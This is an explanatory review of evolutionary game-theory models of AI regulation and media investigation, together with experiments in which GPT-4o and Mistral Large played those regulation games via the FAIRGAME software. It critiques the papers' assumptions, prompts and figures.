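The authors proved that all four groups cannot settle into a mixture of strategies in Model I when $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1. Users can't remain divided because following advice is then always better than never adopting. Mixed equilibria are possible in Model II, but they were uncommon when the authors drew the parameters at random.

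### Finite populations

The replicator equation describes populations so large that luck averages out. Balabanova and colleagues also modelled groups of 100, in which a worse strategy can sometimes spread by chance. A member with payoff $f_A$ looks at another with payoff $f_B$ and copies that person's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}$$

The authors set $\beta=0.1$, which makes imitation very noisy. If the other person earns 0.5 more, the chance of copying them is only about 51%. New strategies appear so rarely that each one either takes over its group or disappears before the next arrives. The populations therefore move between the sixteen uniform states, and the authors calculated how much time they spend in each.

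Small advantages still matter over many steps. In the good outcome in Model I, a regulator saves 0.5 by doing nothing. The formulas imply that if one regulator in a group of 100 is idle and the rest are effective, idleness has about a 4.9% chance of eventually spreading to the whole group. That is about 140 times the chance of effective regulation spreading from one regulator to 99 idle ones, which is about 0.035%.

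The authors first assumed that commentators always investigate. When commentators reported on developers, users trusted their advice and developers built safely without effective regulation. When commentators reported on regulators, full cooperation was stable over a wide range of settings, but not when regulation cost 5 and users gained a little from unsafe AI. Both results agree with the calculations for large populations.

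Commentators were then free to choose their own strategies. Balabanova and her co-authors set the cost of investigation at 5, which they considered a harder test than 0.5, though less realistic. When the reward for correct advice and the penalty for wrong advice were both low, accurate reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased. Raising them restored accurate reporting. Regulators had little reason to act in Model I, but in Model II investigation encouraged effective regulation. Results with a cost of 0.5 were very similar.

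### How much depends on the assumptions

The model assumes that investigation always finds the truth, which makes investigating look more worthwhile than it would be. If investigators are wrong with probability $e$, investigating is worthwhile only if $c_I<(p_w-e)(b_I+c_w)$. When they are wrong a fifth of the time and the cost of investigating is 5, the required reward rises from 9 to nearly 16. The model also assumes that someone eventually finds out whether the advice was right, because the rewards and penalties depend on it. That may be reasonable for a product that fails publicly, but less so for one with hidden or delayed harms.

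Safety collapses without investigative journalism partly because setting $p_w=0.5$ makes other commentary no better than guessing. If commentators who don't investigate do better than that, safe developers gain some business from their advice. In Model I, with the main values, safe development is stable without any investigation if uninvestigated advice is wrong less than about 44% of the time.

Alalawi and colleagues chose the payoffs rather than measuring them. Nobody knows whether a journalist's reward for accuracy is closer to 1 or 9 on a scale where an AI sale is worth 4, so the thresholds can't predict what would happen in a particular country. The inequalities are more useful because they show which costs and benefits to compare. Teesside University gives the lack of data on how well AI policies work as a reason for modelling them, and Alalawi and colleagues present their model as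 a way to work out what policymakers must be assuming when they expect a form of regulation to succeed. These seem fair reasons to build a model before there are data.

The most troublesome assumption is that users gain a little even from unsafe AI. Following advice then always beats never adopting, so users readily become the audience that investigators need. But the model leaves out a third kind of user, who ignores advice and adopts everything. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, this user would get 4 from safe AI and 0.8 from unsafe AI, and so would always do at least as well as a user who follows advice, and often better. If such users spread, unsafe developers would keep their customers and soft regulation would lose its effect.

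If unsafe AI harms users (a negative $\varepsilon$), careful users do have an advantage over those who adopt everything. But both models then gain another stable state, in which nobody investigates, nobody adopts AI, developers build unsafely and regulators do nothing. The good outcome can be stable for the same payoffs, so the result depends on where the populations start. In a society that already distrusts AI, investigators would have too small an audience for their work to be worthwhile.

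Balabanova and colleagues conclude that governments should make developers and regulators, as well as AI systems, more transparent, because this would lower the cost of investigation, $c_I$. In the models, a lower $c_I$ always makes investigation more likely to be worthwhile, but they don't estimate how much a given disclosure rule would reduce it. They also suggest that when regulation is too expensive, information about developers can still make AI safer, whereas information about regulators only leads users to avoid AI.

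## Follow-up studies with language models and a simpler media model

The equations in the previous section assume that people copy whoever earns more. Balabanova and co-authors also had large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on vast amounts of text, play similar games. The LLMs' choices sometimes matched the equations' predictions but depended heavily on which LLM was playing. A later paper returned to equations and left out the regulators. In its mathematical model, media reports can sustain safe development, though in repeated cycles rather than at a steady level.

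### From payoff table to prompt

The group ran its games on FAIRGAME, open-source software that Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) describe in *FAIRGAME*. Han co-wrote that paper, but Balabanova didn't. A researcher supplies two files. One lists the players, their payoffs, the number of rounds and the language model to use, and the other is a text template with blanks. For each player in each round, the software fills in the blanks, sends the text to the model and records its answer. It can also give players personalities or let them exchange messages.

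Balabanova and colleagues published their prompt template for the four-group game. It briefly describes the AI industry, assigns the model a role, lists the payoffs for all sixteen combinations of choices, and instructs the model to maximise its rewards and output only its choice. Every player chooses between "Option A" and "Option B", because the researchers worried that words such as "trust" might change how models responded.

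These labels may also have misled the models about which option was cooperative. In the payoffs, Option A is always the cooperative choice, but the opening description mentions the uncooperative choice first for the regulator, the developer and the user, and the prompt doesn't explain which option is which. A model that matched the options to the description by order would reverse them for those three of the four roles, while a model that used only the payoffs would be unaffected.

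### The four-player experiment

The March 2025 paper used two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral AI's Mistral Large. Each game lasted one round, without messages or personalities, and the same model played all four roles. The paper presents the results in charts and gives no percentages in the text.

Commentators investigated when the reputational reward for correct advice was high enough. When the reward was zero, a larger penalty for wrong advice made them investigate more. This agrees with the mathematical condition, in which only the sum of the reward and the penalty matters. GPT-4o's commentators investigated more than Mistral Large's.

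In Model I, where commentators investigate developers, regulators always defected and developers mostly built safely, as the equations predict. But the regulators' result is weak evidence for the theory. In the sample prompt, Option B gives the regulator a higher payoff whatever the other three players do, so a language model can find the answer by comparing eight pairs of numbers.

The results for Model II, where commentators investigate regulators, fit the theory less well. Regulators still mostly defected, although Mistral Large's cooperated slightly more. The paper also describes developers as "more exploitable" than the theory predicts, which seems to mean that they built safely less often. Balabanova and colleagues treat both results as departures from the theory. But with the main parameter values, the equations also predict that regulators will defect when regulation costs 5, the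 cost in the sample prompt. The paper doesn't make clear which cost was used for the Model II charts, so the regulators' behavior may be consistent with the theory.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the equations describe where populations end up after a long period of copying, whereas a language model in a one-round game has nobody to copy and no past results to learn from.

### The three-player experiment

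A month later, in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) used the same two models in Alalawi and colleagues' earlier game between users, developers and regulators, running it for one round and for ten. In one version, users simply chose whether to adopt AI, and in the other, they could base this choice on the regulator's reputation, which they call conditional trust. Safe AI was worth 4 to a user, and unsafe AI was worth either 0.8 or −0.4.

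The typical results of the one-round games were:

| Version and cost of regulation | Equations | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary trust, 0.5** | Users adopt unsafe AI, regulators idle | Users mostly refuse AI, with some full cooperation | Close to GPT-4o |
| **Ordinary trust, 5** | The same | Users mostly refuse AI, developers divided | Full cooperation |
| **Conditional trust, 0.5** | Full cooperation | Mostly full cooperation | Users refuse AI, others defect |
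| **Conditional trust, 5** | Users refuse AI, others defect | More cooperation than predicted | Users refuse AI, others defect |

With conditional trust, GPT-4o therefore matched the equations when the cost of regulation was low, and Mistral Large matched them when it was high. Buscemi and colleagues conclude in their abstract that LLMs are more "pessimistic" than the players in the equations, but this doesn't describe Mistral Large's full cooperation in the second row.

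Under ordinary trust, GPT-4o's users mostly refused to adopt AI when unsafe AI was worth 0.8 and regulation cost 5. Adopting always gives users a higher payoff than refusing at that value, and they don't bear the cost of regulation. The authors suggest that GPT-4o combined the payoffs with what it had learned about public distrust of AI, but it may also have misread a long list of numbers. In the four-player experiment, users almost always followed advice, which also could not leave them worse off.

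Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o cooperated at first and then less often, while its users' trust stayed low. Mistral Large's players cooperated less at first, but their cooperation recovered after a few rounds. Only Mistral Large's players showed anything like the cooperation that repeated play can sustain.

The authors also gave one player at a time a personality, in one-round games where trust was conditional, regulation was cheap and unsafe AI was harmful. Users could be risk-averse or risk-taking, developers aggressive or cooperative, and regulators lenient or strict. In most cases users refused AI and developers and regulators defected, even with GPT-4o, which had mostly cooperated under conditional trust without personalities. Some of the descriptions nearly dictate the answer, since the prompt told a risk-averse user that "you reject new AI systems to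 avoid uncertainty".

Teesside University lists *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* as a preprint. Buscemi, Daniele Proverbio and Paolo Bova share first authorship, two others share last authorship, and the names in between are in alphabetical order, so Balabanova's place as fourth of eighteen authors does not indicate Balabanova's role. There is no record of what Balabanova contributed.

### What the models' choices are evidence of

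Buscemi and colleagues give several reasons for using language models. The models learn from human writing, so their choices may reflect both the payoffs and how people and institutions behave. The regulation game is not a standard one, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer, as it might have for the prisoner's dilemma. Organisations may also use AI agents to help draft or enforce rules, in which case the agents' behaviour matters even if it doesn't resemble people's.

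The last reason is the strongest, because it doesn't assume that models behave like people. The experiments provide little support for that assumption. They include no human players for comparison, and two models gave opposite answers to the same question about conditional trust. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of model profoundly affects the results, and they compare using different models to using different samples of people. They describe their explanations as hypotheses and warn against automating governance.

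Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that people and AI systems can make the same choice for different reasons and then learn different things from the result. A model that closely matches people's choices today could therefore respond differently from them when a government changes a fine, and people's response to that change is what a regulator would most want to predict.

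### Tests on newer models

No known study repeats the three-player or four-player experiment on newer models, but researchers have tested whether choices in other games depend on the model and the wording. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 1,535 scenarios about AI risks, each built around a two-player game. In the prisoner's dilemma scenarios, Claude 4.5 Opus reached the best joint outcome 98% of the time, GPT-4o 79%, GPT-5.2 59% and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. More capable models were not consistently more cooperative.

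The models' choices also depended on how the games were presented. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma scenarios and to a second game in which mutual defection is disastrous, the share of best joint outcomes fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points, though GPT-4o hardly changed. When they removed the story and left only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, models defected about 91% of the time. In games where players only had to make the same choice, shuffling the order of the options reduced success by 10.5 points. The cooperative choice in the four-player experiment was always Option A, so a preference for the first option would look like cooperation.

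In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models and also found large differences between the models. The results for GPT-4o and Mistral Large therefore may not hold for the systems that a regulator or company would use now.

### Media without regulators

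The group's next media paper, *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, uses no language models. It appeared at the ALIFE conference on artificial life in Kyoto in October 2025. Henrique Correia da Fonseca, a researcher in Lisbon, is the first and corresponding author. Balabanova is fifth of eighteen authors, again at the start of an alphabetical run of names, and there is no record of Balabanova's individual contribution.

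Only users and developers change their strategies in this model. There are no regulators, and the media are two fixed sources of information. Good media investigate developers and are right with probability $q$, but following them has a cost for the user. Bad media are free to follow but no more accurate than a coin toss. A user can follow either source, always adopt or never adopt. The model therefore includes users who adopt regardless of advice, whom the four-group model leaves out. Unsafe AI also harms users.

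In one of the paper's examples, a user gains 0.4 from safe AI and loses 0.8 from unsafe AI. Good media are right 90% of the time and cost 0.05. If $z$ is the share of safe developers, the average payoffs are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{adopt everything:}&\quad 1.2z-0.8\\
\text{follow good media:}&\quad 0.44z-0.13\\
\text{adopt nothing:}&\quad 0
\end{aligned}$$

Following good media is the best choice when between about 30% and 88% of developers are safe. Below that range, adopting nothing is better, and above it, the risk is too small to justify checking. Following bad media is never the best choice, because it earns exactly half as much as adopting everything.

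A developer earns 0.4 from each sale and pays 0.2 to build safely. If $g$ is the share of users who follow good media, building safely changes a developer's payoff by

$$0.4(2q-1)g-0.2$$

With $q=0.9$, safe development spreads only while more than 62.5% of users follow good media. If those media were right no more than 75% of the time, safe development could not spread even if every user followed them.

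These thresholds explain the cycles. When many users follow good media, developers become safer. Once nearly all developers are safe, users stop paying for information and adopt everything. Developers then have no reason to pay for safety, so unsafe ones return and good media become worth paying for again.

The cycle can also fail if too few developers are safe. Users then give up on AI before enough of them have turned to good media, and the population settles into unsafe development and no adoption. In the example, with users initially divided equally among the four strategies, a population that started with 50% safe developers cycled, but one that started with 45% collapsed. Of about 1.17 million starting points tested, 38.6% led to collapse.

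The cooperation rate averaged 0.54 across all the starting points. This rate is the mean of the share of safe developers and the share of users who adopt AI, so it isn't the share of users with safe AI. A population in which everyone adopts unsafe AI would still score 0.5.

The exact figures also need checking. The printed equations for users contain a factor, one minus the strategy's share, that doesn't belong in a replicator equation with four strategies. If the calculations included it, correcting them could change the 38.6% figure. The paper also reports cooperation when good media cost up to about 0.35, but with the payoffs above, good media are never a user's best choice once they cost more than about 0.21.

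The same cycles appeared without those equations when the authors simulated 100 users and 50 developers who copied each other and occasionally tried a strategy at random. These populations recovered even when nobody cooperated at the start, because random experiments kept bringing back safe developers and users of good media.

The authors give real examples of media pressure. In one, after a 2024 investigation by the news site Vox, OpenAI removed contract terms that stopped departing employees from criticising it. This case shows that publicity can change a company's behaviour, but it doesn't show that companies change because they lose customers, as they do in the model. The model leaves out media bias, users with several sources of information, and harm to people other than the user, such as discrimination. The authors conclude that governments still need to enforce safety.

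### Use by other researchers

Later work has mostly cited these papers rather than built on them. Cobben and colleagues list both language-model papers as work on regulation but don't use their games or results. *The Two Genie Game* (2026), a study of AI governance, includes *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* in its references. Han and colleagues cite both media papers among models of AI development and regulation, though Han also co-wrote both media papers.

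The software has seen more practical use. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) extends FAIRGAME to public goods games with several players and to prisoner's dilemmas with larger or smaller payoffs. Buscemi and Han co-wrote it, so it isn't independent of the original group either.
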